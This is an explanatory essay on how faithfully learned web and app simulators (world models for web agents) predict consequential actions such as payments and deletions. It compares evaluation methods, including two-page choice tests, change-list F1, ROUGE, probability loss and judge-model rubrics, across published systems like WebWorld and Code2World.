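# Measuring how faithfully learned web simulators predict consequential actions

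## Learned web simulators and consequential actions

A learned web simulator is a model that takes a web page or app screen and an action, such as a click on a particular button, and predicts what will appear next without contacting the real site or app. Most are large language models. Some developers train them on recordings of browsing sessions, while others prompt a general-purpose model to make the predictions. Researchers call these simulators web world models, or graphical user interface (GUI) world models when they also cover phone and desktop apps. They mainly serve web agents, programs in which a language model reads a page, picks an action and carries it out in a browser.

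Letting an agent learn on live sites is slow, and some of its mistakes are permanent. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Web Agents with World Models*, use the example of an agent that repeatedly buys a non-refundable flight ticket to explain why a simulator is needed. Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *WebWorld*, likewise list sensitive forms and transactions among the reasons to train agents in simulation. Since payments, submissions and deletions are a good part of the case for building these simulators, we should ask whether anyone has checked that the simulators predict them well.

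### What goes in and what comes out

One step of a browsing session, or transition, consists of the page before an action, the action, and the page after it. Xiao and colleagues write the simulator as a probability distribution over the next page:

$$s_{t+1} \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid I, h_t), \qquad h_t = (s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_t, a_t)$$

Here $I$ is the agent's instruction (such as "book a flight"), $s_t$ is the page at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action at that step, and $\theta$ is the set of model weights. The history $h_t$ holds every page and action so far, including the action whose result the model has to predict. Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the probability of the next page in each recorded session. The pages are text, mostly accessibility trees, which are outlines of a page's buttons, fields and labels that browsers produce for screen readers. These outlines are much shorter than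 raw HTML. To simulate several steps, the developer feeds each predicted page back into the history, and the resulting sequence is called a rollout.

Other designs use shorter inputs and outputs. Chae and colleagues give their model only the instruction, the current page and the action, and train it to describe in plain language what changes, such as a new price. They chose this design because an accessibility tree in their data averaged about 4,000 tokens, most of which stayed the same from one step to the next. But if the agent paid a bill two steps ago and the current page does not mention it, nothing in the model's input records the payment.

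Developers use the predictions in two ways, and a wrong prediction does different damage in each. Xiao and colleagues use WebWorld to generate training trajectories, which are sequences of pages and actions from which an agent can learn. They take a specific task, such as booking a flight to London on a given date, make it vaguer, such as booking some flight at some time, and let an agent pursue the vaguer goal in the simulator. A language model then writes a specific task that fits what the agent did, and the agent attempts it. The 8,000 successful attempts go into a training set. If the simulator gets the effect of a payment button wrong, the error passes into the agent's training.

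A simulator can also preview candidate actions while an agent is at work. In the version of Chae and colleagues, the agent proposes $k$ actions, the simulator predicts the result of each, a separate language model $V$ scores each predicted result against the instruction, and the agent carries out the action with the highest score:

$$\hat a_t = \underset{a_t^i \in \{a_t^1,\ldots,a_t^k\}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; V(I, o_t, a_t^i, \tilde o_{t+1}^i)$$

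The symbol $o_t$ is the current page, and $\tilde o_{t+1}^i$ is the predicted description of what candidate $i$ would do. A bad prediction can cost money immediately. If the prediction for a "Continue" button shows another form to fill in, but the button actually places the order, an agent that clicks it will make an unintended purchase.

### The page shows only part of the site

A website's servers hold data that affect the next page but don't appear on the current one. Chae and colleagues therefore treat web navigation as a partially observable process, in which an action changes a hidden state and the agent receives only an observation of the result. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) divides that state into persistent state, which covers server-side data, cookies and the browser's local storage, and temporary state, which includes the open page's elements, the scroll position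 and the open tabs.

The notation can mislead at this point. What Xiao and colleagues write as $s_t$ is the text of a page, so in the terms of Chae and colleagues it is an observation and the real state lies behind it. Writing $z$ for that full hidden state and $o$ for what the page shows, the best possible prediction is an average over every hidden state that fits the history:

$$P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h_t)\, P(o_{t+1} \mid z, a_t)$$

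When an agent opens a menu, nearly all the hidden states that fit the history lead to the same next page, so summing over them hardly affects the prediction. When it submits a payment, those states may lead to very different pages. In that case, even a perfect simulator could only assign the right probability to each possible page, because the history alone doesn't determine which one will appear.

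### Which actions are consequential

An action is consequential if it has a lasting effect beyond the page display, such as changing a server record, file or balance, or sending a message. A consequential action is irreversible if the user has no ordinary way to undo it. Following links, scrolling and opening menus are benign navigation. Almost any page view adds a line to some server's log, so a change counts only if the user or somebody else could later encounter it.

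The type of input does not show whether an action is consequential. A click can open a link or delete an account. Pressing Enter in a text box can run a search or send a message, and a submitted form can be a search query or a payment. Labels help, but they can mislead. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that rated clicking a "Checkout" button as high-risk, although the button only took the user to the next step of a booking. The paper attributes the error to reliance on surface cues such as the button's label. In another of its cases, ticking a checkbox to acknowledge a legal notice in a US passport application sounds consequential but commits the applicant to nothing before the final "Submit".

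WebGuard is a dataset for guardrails, models that rate the risk of an agent's action before the agent takes it. Human annotators sorted real actions on real sites into three risk tiers.

| Tier | Definition | Examples | Actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Trivial effects that change no lasting state; the user can undo them at once | Typing a review without submitting it, following a link, using a search bar | 1,564 | 32% |
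| LOW | Minor, reversible effects on the individual user alone | Logging out, changing the language, adding an item to a cart | 2,284 | 46% |
| HIGH | Significant or irreversible effects, possibly on other people, or with legal, financial or ethical risk | Posting a public review, sending an email, deleting an account | 1,108 | 22% |

Zheng and colleagues report a dataset of 4,939 actions from 193 websites in 22 domains, but the tier counts add up to 4,956. The difference is too small to affect the rounded shares. These shares don't represent ordinary browsing, because each annotator had up to an hour on a site to find every state-changing action. The 1,564 safe actions come to about eight per site, fewer than the links on most home pages.

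The annotators received training and took a qualification test, and three reviewers checked the labels. However, neither the paper nor the summary by Scale AI, the data company whose researchers took part in the project, reports a statistic for agreement between annotators. The "Checkout" case suggests that one would be useful. Zheng and colleagues give its true label as LOW, but they describe the click as "trivially reversible" and as only a step forward in the booking, which would make it SAFE as I read the schema.

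Models often predict the tiers incorrectly. Without extra training, the best average accuracy that Zheng and colleagues report is 57.5%, for GPT-4o; a small model that they fine-tuned on WebGuard reached about 80%. Newer models may well do better than those of 2025. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models lack a grounded understanding of how actions change a site, and they suggest stronger world models as a remedy. That remedy depends on simulators that predict consequential actions correctly.

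WebOperator is a search method that classifies actions for a different purpose. Its agent tries one path through a site, backs up, and tries another. Backing up works only while nothing lasting has changed, so Dihan and colleagues call an action safe if it alters only temporary state and destructive if it alters persistent state. Navigation to a new address counts as safe. Two other classes, for actions that end the search and actions that cannot run, do not concern consequences. After a destructive action, WebOperator discards every earlier state and restarts the search from the current page.

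Since the agent cannot inspect the server, WebOperator guesses twice whether an action is safe or destructive. Before the action, it flags button clicks and presses of the Enter key, but lets through links and buttons with labels like "back" or "search". After the action, it checks the browser's network traffic. It treats a GET request, which by convention only fetches data, as a sign of a safe action, and POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests as signs of a destructive one. The second check confirmed only about 37% of the actions flagged by the first, so most of the flagged actions were harmless by this test. The traffic test is also a rule of thumb, because some sites send ordinary searches by POST, and a badly built site can change a record when someone follows a plain link.

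The two schemes classify some actions differently. Adding an item to a cart is LOW in WebGuard but destructive in WebOperator's sense, because it normally changes a cookie or a server record. WebGuard's LOW and HIGH tiers together roughly cover the consequential actions, as defined above, and so does WebOperator's "destructive" category. Neither scheme separates irreversible actions from the rest. WebGuard's HIGH tier covers actions that are significant *or* irreversible, so it includes posting a public review, which the user can usually delete.

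### One button, five results

A bank's transfer page shows a balance of 1,200, the payee's name, an amount of 500 and a button labelled "Send 500". When an agent clicks the button, at least five things can happen.

| Result | What changes on screen | What changes on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Success | A confirmation page appears, with a reference number and a new balance of 700 | The balance falls to 700; the bank records the payment and sends the money |
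| Confirmation dialog | A box asks the user to confirm the transfer | Nothing lasting; the money stays put until the user confirms |
| Validation error | A message appears beside a field, for instance because the account number is a digit short | Nothing; the form may never leave the browser |
| Insufficient funds | An error banner appears; the page still shows 1,200 | The balance stays the same; the bank may log a refused payment |
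| Duplicate payment | A confirmation page appears, with a reference number and a new balance of 200 | A second 500 leaves the account, on top of an earlier payment |

The page before the click can be the same in all five cases. Funds can be insufficient even though the page shows 1,200 if a pending card purchase has tied up 900 of it. A duplicate occurs if an earlier click went through but the bank's reply never reached the browser, so the page still shows the old balance and the button. Some banks catch such repeats, but the one in the example does not. If the simulator's history includes the earlier click, it contains some evidence of a possible duplicate, but it contains no evidence of the card purchase unless an earlier page mentioned it.

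A successful payment and a duplicate payment lead to almost identical confirmation pages. Apart from the reference number, the pages differ only in one figure, 700 for the success and 200 for the duplicate, although the duplicate has cost the user an extra 500. Insufficient funds and a validation error also look similar, because each shows a message on an otherwise unchanged form, but correcting a digit fixes only the validation error.

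This button is also hard to classify. WebOperator's first check would flag it. Its second would probably count both a refused payment and a successful one as destructive, because the browser sends the form by POST either way. Telling them apart for certain requires the bank's own records. Under WebGuard's schema, a click that sends the money is HIGH, while a click that only opens a confirmation box fits SAFE, so the same button can get different labels depending on the state of the site.

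The confirmation dialog may be missing from the recorded data. Dihan and colleagues note that pop-ups made with JavaScript's built-in alert function do not appear in the standard accessibility tree, so WebOperator adds them by hand. If the bank's dialog is a similar built-in pop-up, a recorder without that fix could store the same page before and after the click. Xiao and colleagues filter WebWorld's training data to remove transitions with no observable change. This makes sense for pages that failed to load, but it could also remove dialogs like this one.

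They also report that WebWorld tends to predict overly optimistic outcomes that suit the agent's action. Part of the training data may encourage this, because Xiao and colleagues kept only the successful sessions from those in which agents carried out set tasks. On the bank page, a simulator with that bias would tend to predict the confirmation page and a balance of 700, whatever the real bank would do.

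## Comparing the predicted page with the recorded one

Comparing a prediction with a recorded page is the most direct check on the optimism that Xiao and colleagues found in WebWorld. If a browser saved the error page that followed a click, a simulator that predicted a confirmation gets no credit, however convincing its page looks. A program can make the comparison, so the same prediction gets the same score every time and in every laboratory. Scores from a judge model, which is a language model prompted to grade predictions, may not be reproducible, because the model's owner may update or withdraw it. Chae and colleagues also wrote in 2024 that a judge might bias the evaluation, and that researchers did not agree that language models could grade predicted pages at all. They avoided the need for grading by asking models to choose an answer.

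### Choosing between two pages

Chae and colleagues sampled 100 instructions from WebArena, a benchmark whose tasks cover a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site, a content management system and a map, and recorded people carrying them out. Each test item gave a model the current page, the person's action and two candidates for the next page. The candidates were the page that actually came next and a wrong page from the same session, chosen because its text was the most similar to the right one according to difflib, a Python text-comparison tool. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) averaged 54.75%, and humans did far better. Guessing gives 50%, and with 100 items luck alone moves a single model's score by about five points either way, so the models showed barely any skill. These models are now two years old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

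In the paper's sample item, a shopper takes a consequential action by clicking "Add to Wish List" beside a packet of tea. Both candidate pages are titled "My Wish List", and the portions printed in the paper list the same links in the same order. They differ mainly in the numbers that the browser tool assigns to elements and in a flag for a page that is still loading. A correct choice might therefore depend on what the model has learned about wish lists or on the numbering.

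Taking the wrong option from the same session creates a more general problem, because a session records only what happened. If someone submits a form and the site accepts it, the other pages in the session are the form itself and whatever came before and after. The session doesn't include the page the site would have shown if it had rejected the form, unless the person failed first and then tried again. So the test mostly measures whether a model can tell the result of a submission from other stages of the task, which a model can do just by knowing that confirmations follow forms.

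*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) uses a better source of wrong options, the pages that other actions led to from the same starting page. It starts with Go-Browse, a collection of agent sessions on WebArena sites. Different sessions often pass through the same page and then go different ways, so the researchers merged the repeated pages into a graph. This gave them 7,730 decision points from 2,839 sessions, where the data show the results of several actions taken from one page. From these they made 30,920 pairs, each containing the pages that two different actions led to, and set some aside for testing.

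The simulator receives the instruction, the history, the current page and one action, and describes the next page in free text. A judge model, Qwen3-32B, then sees the description and the two recorded pages in random order, and picks the page that fits the description. The judge does not see the action or the starting page, so it has to rely on the description. The paper calls this predicted-state matching. Using a language model as the judge weakens the claim that the method is free of opinion, but the recording still determines which answer is right.

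| Simulator | What it writes | Matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B trained by predicted-state matching | Free text | 80.80% |
| WebDreamer-7B | A description of the change | 74.51% |
| WebWorld-8B | An accessibility tree | 70.17% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted only | Free text | 62.86% |
| GPT-4o, prompted only | Free text | 49.40% |
| Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on the same data | An accessibility tree | 47.77% |

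A judge guessing at random would score 50%. If the judge guesses at random whenever it does not recognise the page, an accuracy of $a$ means that it recognised a share $2a-1$ of the pages. That share is about 62% for the best simulator, 49% for WebDreamer and 40% for WebWorld.

The last row is the most informative because it uses the same base model and data as the first. Training the model to write out the whole tree left it no better than guessing, and worse than before training. The paper's explanation is that in a full tree, the relevant change is obscured by everything that stayed the same. Short predictions may also have hurt WebWorld's results. They averaged 413 tokens in this test, while a tree in Chae and colleagues' data took up about 4,000, so many of them probably covered only part of a page.

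The choice of judge affects the margins. Qwen3-32B had also supplied the training reward for the winning simulator, so the researchers repeated the test with two other judges. With Llama-3.1-70B, the simulator's lead over WebDreamer shrank from 6.3 points to 3.2, and its lead over WebWorld from 10.6 to 3.3. The same simulator still won, but a good part of its advantage may have come from being trained on Qwen3-32B's scores.

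Two of the paper's examples concern consequential actions. In the first, an agent filling in a form for a new forum post is choosing which forum to post in. The winning simulator correctly predicts that a list of forums opens. WebDreamer wrongly predicts that this harmless step will submit the form, which would publish the post. Predicted-state matching can catch that error if another session pressed the submit button on the same page.

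In the second, the agent clicks a link to a project's files, and the winning prediction is little more than a statement that the page will show files because the "Files" link was clicked. The judge was never shown the action but could read it in the description. A simulator could likewise write that somebody pressed "Send 500" and that the page shows the result, and the judge would prefer any outcome of the transfer to the page behind "Cancel". The wrong option always comes from a *different* action, so the judge never has to choose between an accepted submission and a refused one.

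The graph itself might contain such pairs, because the researchers treat two visits as the same state if their accessibility trees match, even though the site's server may have held different data each time. One action could then have two recorded results at the same point in the graph. The paper does not test on these cases, though they would make much harder test items.

### Listing what changed

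Comparing the elements of the predicted and recorded pages can measure how much of the change a simulator got right, while choosing between two pages gives only a single right or wrong answer. Chae and colleagues developed the usual method for comparing elements, originally to make training data.

They treat each page as a list of elements, where every element has a name $n$ (such as "My Cart"), a role $r$ (such as "link") and a location $l$ in the list. For each element $i$ on the old page and each element $j$ on the new one, they compute the cost of treating the two as the same element. Written so that every disagreement adds to the cost, it is:

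$$C_{ij} = \omega_n\,\mathbf{1}[n_i \neq n_j] + \omega_r\,\mathbf{1}[r_i \neq r_j] + \omega_l\,|l_i - l_j|$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and the weights $\omega$ set how much each kind of disagreement counts. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total weighted disagreement.

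Suppose a shopper clicks "Add to Cart" and the link "My Cart" becomes "My Cart, 1 item". The link's name has changed, but its role and location have not, so the algorithm matches the old link with the new one and the change list records it as UPDATED. A new banner saying that the item is in the cart has no match on the old page, so it is listed as ADDED. An old element with no match on the new page would be listed as DELETED. A language model then turns the list into the short description that the simulator of Chae and colleagues learns to predict.

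The method works best when a page changes in place. Many submissions replace the whole page, and the Hungarian algorithm can then pair unrelated elements, such as a form's "Cancel" button and a receipt's "Print" button, unless an extra rule prevents it. In one such case, when the new page is much longer than the old one, the published procedure skips the matching and keeps the entire new page.

Once the changes are in a list, a program can score them without a judge. *RLVR-World* (2025) does this with the data of Chae and colleagues. Its simulator predicts the list of changed items, and the score depends on three counts. True positives (TP) are predicted changes that match the record, false positives (FP) are predicted changes that do not, and false negatives (FN) are recorded changes that the simulator missed:

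$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

*RLVR-World* also uses $F_1$ as the reward in training, where a score has to be cheap enough to compute for every attempt.

A small example shows why it makes sense to score only the changes. Suppose an action changes 3 of a page's 200 elements. One simulator copies the old page. Another predicts 2 of the changes correctly but also alters 2 elements that should have stayed the same. Both get 197 of the 200 elements right, but only the second predicts any of the changes.

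| Prediction | Elements correct | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the old page | 98.5% | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| 4 changes, 2 of them right | 98.5% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Both simulators get 197 elements right, so a score over the whole page can't distinguish them, even though the second found two of the three real changes and the first found none. Any whole-page score that gives credit for unchanged elements has this weakness, and it gets worse as pages get longer.

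Sometimes the right prediction is that nothing happens, as when a site ignores a click on a button. A plain $F_1$ would then be undefined, since both lists of changes are empty. *RLVR-World* avoids this by having the simulator output the item "None", which counts as a change. A correct prediction of no change then scores 1, and a made-up success message scores 0. This is an advantage for consequential actions, as long as the dataset keeps steps where nothing changes. Xiao and colleagues filtered such steps out of WebWorld's training data.

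Two weaknesses remain. First, $F_1$ counts every changed element equally, so a new account balance matters no more than a new heading. Second, someone has to decide whether an update counts as correct when the simulator names the right element but gives it the wrong value. Accepting such updates would let a simulator predict a balance of 700 where the bank shows 200 without losing points, but rejecting them would penalize it for failing to guess a random reference number, which no simulator could do. A sensible rule would require exact values for amounts, recipients and statuses, and accept anything of the right form for a reference number. This takes more work than a general-purpose script because someone has to mark the type of each field.

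### Comparing descriptions in words

When a simulator describes the change in prose, the program has to compare two texts. ROUGE, a family of measures designed for summaries, counts the words or short word sequences that the two have in common. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a vector that reflects its context, matches each vector with the most similar one in the other text, and averages the similarities. Both give repeatable scores if everyone uses the same settings and, for BERTScore, the same language model.

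Neither is a good test of whether an action succeeded. Suppose that a customer tries to cancel an order, and the recorded description reads "The order was not cancelled and the card will be charged 90 dollars". The simplest version of ROUGE counts single words and can combine precision and recall in the same $F_1$ formula as above:

| Predicted description | Words in common | ROUGE score | True? |
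|---|---|---|---|
| The same sentence without "not" | 12 | 0.96 | No |
| The same sentence with "900" for "90" | 12 | 0.92 | No |
| "Cancellation failed, so the customer still pays 90 dollars" | 3 | 0.27 | Yes |

The scores are almost the reverse of what a test of consequences needs. BERTScore would give the paraphrase more credit, since "pays" and "charged" have similar meanings, but it wouldn't necessarily give the two false sentences low scores. Both 90 and 900 look like amounts of money, and when "not" is dropped, the other twelve words still have close matches.

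ROUGE and BERTScore may have been used less to evaluate web simulators than the literature suggests. Xiao and colleagues write that Chae and colleagues used them to measure coverage, the share of the recorded information that a prediction contains, but the appendix by Chae and colleagues describes a different procedure. They split the recorded and predicted descriptions into sentences and asked GPT-4o whether the prediction contained the information in each recorded sentence. On 100 samples, their fine-tuned simulator covered 42.99% of the sentences, GPT-4o covered 33.85%, and GPT-4o-mini covered 33.50%. The coverage score therefore depends on a language model's judgment, which the same researchers had avoided in their two-choice test.

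Coverage also measures only what a prediction leaves out, so a simulator can add any number of false sentences without lowering its score. Such inventions are common. When Chae and colleagues had a person sort 50 wrong predictions by type, 42% described things that could not have appeared, such as products that the shop did not sell. Another 24% were true but too vague to be useful. Coverage might penalise the vague predictions, but it would miss the inventions unless they displaced something true.

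The reference itself can also contain errors. A language model writes the recorded description from the change list, and if it leaves out a changed price, the comparison can't recover it. Scoring the change list directly avoids this step, which is a good reason to prefer it where a simulator's output allows.

### Scoring the whole tree

Some simulators predict an entire accessibility tree, and researchers have tried to score its structure and content separately. In *WebEvolver*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) alternate between training an agent and training a simulator, both of which start from the open model Llama-3.3-70B. They use GPT-4o to compare each predicted tree with the recorded one on three measures: structural correctness, similarity of content, and whether the page as a whole makes sense and works as it should. GPT-4o scores each measure from 0 to 3, and the researchers convert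 the scores to percentages.

| Simulator | Structure | Similarity | Overall | Structure, first step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 40.62 | 33.26 | 37.85 | 41.24 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 39.04 | 32.25 | 38.77 | 43.64 |
| WebEvolver, first round of training | 49.23 | 37.83 | 43.15 | 55.44 |
| WebEvolver, second round | 56.79 | 44.77 | 51.82 | 75.96 |

The first three columns of scores average over rollouts of different lengths, and errors accumulate with each step. For the final simulator, similarity falls from 63.56 after one step to 45.14 after two and 35.82 after three.

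The paper defines structural correctness in two different ways. In the text, the tree must have valid syntax. In the judge's prompt, the hierarchy and interactive elements must match the recording, so a tree could easily pass the first test and fail the second. The prompt also allows GPT-4o to count a page from a recipe site as a success if it contains the necessary recipe, "no matter hallucination", and does not require it to check the facts in search results. Fang and colleagues argue that invented content does little harm in their training method and may even make the data more varied. That seems fair for recipes, but the same tolerance would let a simulator invent an account balance. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how faithfully a simulator predicts payments, even though each prediction is compared with a recorded page.

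Xiao and colleagues reject all these measures for the open web. They say that structural scores are uniformly low because HTML varies so much, and that scores based on meaning fail to separate good simulators from bad ones when the changes are complex. The appendix they cite for details only classifies earlier evaluation methods and gives no figures to support either claim.

Defenders of recorded comparison have a decent answer to the first claim. The structural scores that Fang and colleagues report range from about 41 to 76 on the first step and rise with each round of training, so they are not uniformly low. They are based on accessibility trees, which leave out most of the styling that makes raw HTML so variable. However, GPT-4o produced these scores, so they don't prove that a program would separate the simulators equally well. Even if a program's scores were all low, they could still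 rank the simulators correctly. The measure would fail if random variation between pages obscured the differences between simulators.

One way to estimate the highest score a simulator could be expected to reach is to load the same real page twice and score one copy against the other. If two genuine copies agree on only 70% of their elements, a simulator that scores 65% is doing very well. Neither Fang and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues report such a ceiling. Some of the variation between copies is easy to remove. Chae and colleagues mention that element numbers can change when a browser reloads identical content, so a scorer should ignore them.

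The second claim has more support, though that support comes from other people's data. In the coverage test of Chae and colleagues, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored within 0.4 points of each other. The two models may have been equally poor at the task, but it is reasonable to suspect that the measure was too blunt to tell them apart. Simulators' scores on predicted-state matching vary much more, from 48% to 81%, which suggests that comparison with a recording can distinguish between simulators when the test concentrates on what an action changed. The objection therefore applies more to scoring whole pages and loose descriptions than to using recordings.

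### When several next pages are possible

A recording contains one outcome, but when a site has hidden state, several may have been possible. Suppose a site accepts 90% of the submissions made from identical-looking pages and refuses the rest. A simulator that must predict a single page scores highest by never predicting a refusal, because always predicting acceptance will match the recording 90% of the time.

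Scoring probabilities is fairer. Instead of asking whether the predicted page matches, the tester asks how much probability the simulator gave to the page that really appeared, and takes the negative logarithm as a penalty. In the example, a simulator that gives acceptance 90% and refusal 10% has an average penalty of:

$$-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.33$$

A simulator that gives acceptance a 99.9% probability has an average penalty of about 0.69, because each of the rare refusals adds a large penalty. A simulator that gives refusals a more realistic probability has a lower average penalty. Both predict acceptance as the most likely result, so a test that only checks whether that result matches the recorded one rates them equally.

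Language models make this kind of scoring easy because they assign a probability to every token they could write next. The score is the same loss that developers reduce in training, computed on pages the model has not seen. Xiao and colleagues measured it for WebWorld models of six sizes and found that it fell steadily as training compute increased, following a power law with no sign of levelling off. The score needs no judge and doesn't penalize a simulator for dividing probability among several possible pages.

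Loss does bring back the problem of the 200 elements, because it is normally averaged over all the tokens on a page, and most of those repeat the old page. If one token on a 4,000-token page carries the new balance, a simulator that gives the correct figure a probability of 1% instead of 99% raises the loss on that token by about 4.6, but the page average by only about 0.001. A tester could avoid this by computing the loss only on the elements in the change list. The score would still be repeatable, and unchanged menus and footers would no longer dilute the penalty for a wrong balance.

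## Asking a judge model whether the prediction is right and realistic

Even a loss computed only on the changed elements measures how well a simulator predicted the exact text of one recorded page. If an agent clicks "Latest news", no simulator can predict today's headlines, and any sensible list of articles would be an acceptable prediction. A bank might head its confirmation page "Payment sent" or "Transfer complete", and a program that compares text needs a rule for every variant. A person would check whether the payment had gone through. The case for a judge model is that it can make the same check on thousands of pages, however the simulator words them.

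Chae and colleagues avoided judges for fear of bias, but several later groups have built their main tests around them.

### Scoring the effect and the realism

Xiao and colleagues built a test set called WebWorld-Bench and used GPT-4o as a judge to assign two scores, the Factuality Score and the Web Turing Score.

For the Factuality Score, GPT-4o receives the session so far, the action, the predicted page and the recorded page. Its instructions are to identify the action's intended main effect, check whether the prediction contains that effect, and consult the recorded page to understand what should have happened. It then chooses one of four scores:

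| Score | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | The main effect is present and unambiguous; small differences don't matter |
| 0.7 | The main effect is mostly present, but something is clearly incomplete |
| 0.4 | The action affected the right kind of element, but the effect is largely wrong |
| 0.0 | The main effect is absent |

For the Web Turing Score, GPT-4o receives the session, the action and two unlabelled pages, one from a real browser and one from the simulator. It picks the more believable page, and the score is the percentage of cases where it picks the simulator's. If the pages were indistinguishable, the score would be 50, so 50 is the natural target.

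WebWorld-32B averaged 71.0 on factuality, against 71.3 for Claude Opus 4.1. The Turing scores were much lower. Opus 4.1 averaged the highest at 47.4, while WebWorld-14B averaged 44.7 and Qwen3-8B without WebWorld's training averaged 17.4. Under the same assumption about guessing as for predicted-state matching, a Turing score of $T$ (as a fraction) means the judge spotted a share $1-2T$ of the generated pages, or about 5% for Opus 4.1, 11% for WebWorld-14B and 65% for Qwen3-8B.

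A Turing score near 50 can mean that the simulator is good or that the judge is poor. GPT-4o was one of the four models that barely beat chance when Chae and colleagues asked them which of two pages came next. The judge makes a similar choice in the Turing comparison, although odd repetitions may make generated pages easier to spot.

Another reason the factuality average is ambiguous is that Xiao and colleagues don't report how often each of the four scores occurred. A simulator could average about 71 by getting every main effect mostly right, or by getting 71% of them perfectly right and the rest completely wrong. The second simulator is far more dangerous for an agent that is about to make a payment.

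A model can also score low on factuality but high on realism. In the part of the benchmark that asks for a description of the change in words instead of a page, Opus 4.1 scored only 29.4 on factuality, yet the judge, GPT-4o, found its descriptions more believable than the reference 63% of the time. The reference descriptions were probably written by a language model too, so the comparison isn't quite with reality.

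The scores also depend on output format, although avoiding this was supposed to be an advantage of using a judge. A model trained on Chae and colleagues' data, which consist of descriptions, averaged 11.1 on factuality across the whole benchmark. On the part that asks for descriptions, it scored 28.5, not far below GPT-4o's 34.2. Xiao and colleagues attribute the low scores of such rivals to mismatched output formats rather than weak models. The averages are therefore a poor basis for comparing WebWorld with simulators that describe changes in prose.

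### Applying the rubric to a bank transfer

On the bank page from earlier, an agent clicks "Send 500" to pay Anna Berg. The table gives the factuality scores that a judge could defend in three cases. These scores are an interpretation of the rubric, not measured results.

| What the bank does | What the simulator predicts | Score if the judge looks for the intended effect | Score if the judge goes by the recorded page |
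|---|---|---|---|
| Sends 500 to Anna Berg | A confirmation of 500 sent to Anton Berg | 1.0 | 0.7 or 0.4 |
| Refuses the transfer | A confirmation of 500 sent to Anna Berg | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Refuses the transfer | A refusal | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The two columns of scores differ because the judge's instructions conflict. The judge has to identify the *intended* main effect of the action, which for a "Send" button is that the money is sent. By that standard, a predicted confirmation page earns full marks even if the bank refused the transfer, and a correct prediction of the refusal gets zero. But the prompt also describes the recorded page as a reference for what the correct next state should look like. This supports the scores in the last column, and a capable judge would probably follow it when the recorded page shows a plain refusal. It would be safer to have the judge check whether the prediction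 shows the *actual* effect.

It is harder to say how the judge should score a wrong recipient, because of the instruction to ignore minor differences. The instruction makes sense for most pages, where adverts, clock times and reference numbers change on every visit. It covers only differences unrelated to the main effect, which clearly excludes the recipient of a payment. However, the description of the top score repeats the instruction without this limit. "Anton" and "Anna" differ by a few letters on an otherwise identical page, so a judge could reasonably give the prediction 1.0 even though the money would have gone to the wrong person.

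The size of a difference on the page is thus a bad guide to its importance. The rule suggested earlier for change lists, that recipients, amounts and statuses must match exactly, would also help here if the judge answered a separate yes-or-no question about each.

The Turing comparison is less likely to catch a false success. Its judge doesn't know which page is the recorded one, and its instructions describe a believable result as a logical and complete consequence of the action. Suppose the account shows 1,200 and the recorded page rejects a 500 payment for insufficient funds. A simulator that wrongly predicted a confirmation could win the comparison, because the confirmation fits that description better than the error does.

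### Four measures for phone screens

*Code2World* (Zheng, Zhong et al., 2026) divides the judge's task into four parts. (The first author is not the Zheng of WebGuard.) The simulator, also called Code2World, takes a screenshot of a phone app and an action, writes HTML for the next screen, and renders it as an image in a browser. The paper mentions payments and deletions as actions that an agent should be able to try in simulation first.

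Let $I_t$ be the screenshot before the action $a_t$, $\hat I_{t+1}$ the predicted screen, $I^*_{t+1}$ the recorded one, and $\mathcal{D}$ the test set. The first two measures, action adherence and action identifiability, concern the logic of the change:

$$S_{ad} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum J_{act}(I_t, a_t, \hat I_{t+1}), \qquad S_{id} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum \mathbf{1}\!\left[J_{inv}(I_t, \hat I_{t+1}) = \text{type}(a_t)\right]$$

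For adherence, the judge $J_{act}$ scores from 0 to 10 how well the predicted screen follows from the action. For identifiability, the judge $J_{inv}$ receives the two screens without the action and classifies what happened between them as one of eight kinds of action, including a click, a scroll, typed text and waiting, or as "none" if the change makes no sense.

The other two measures compare the prediction with the recorded screen:

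$$S_{ele},\, S_{lay} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum J_{vis}(I^*_{t+1}, \hat I_{t+1})$$

Element alignment, $S_{ele}$, covers whether the main buttons, titles and text blocks are present, in the right place and the right size. Layout integrity, $S_{lay}$, covers the screen's overall structure and visual hierarchy. The judge scores each from 1 to 10, and the paper reports all four measures on a scale up to 100.

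| Simulator and test set | Adherence | Identifiability | Elements | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code2World, familiar type of device | 94.3 | 88.6 | 71.4 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5, familiar type of device | 94.0 | 90.2 | 74.1 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, familiar type of device | 59.2 | 65.8 | 43.1 | 42.7 |
| Code2World, new devices and tasks across apps | 92.7 | 78.2 | 55.5 | 49.8 |
| GPT-5, new devices and tasks across apps | 93.5 | 78.2 | 64.4 | 60.3 |

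When Code2World is tested on unfamiliar devices, its adherence score falls by less than two points, but its element score falls by 16 points and its layout score by 21. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the simulator has learned how interfaces behave and only has more trouble reproducing the new designs. They may be right, but the adherence judge never receives the recorded screen, so it can't detect when a plausible prediction differs from what happened. A simulator could predict the wrong outcome more often on unfamiliar apps and keep the same adherence score, as long as its wrong outcomes looked reasonable.

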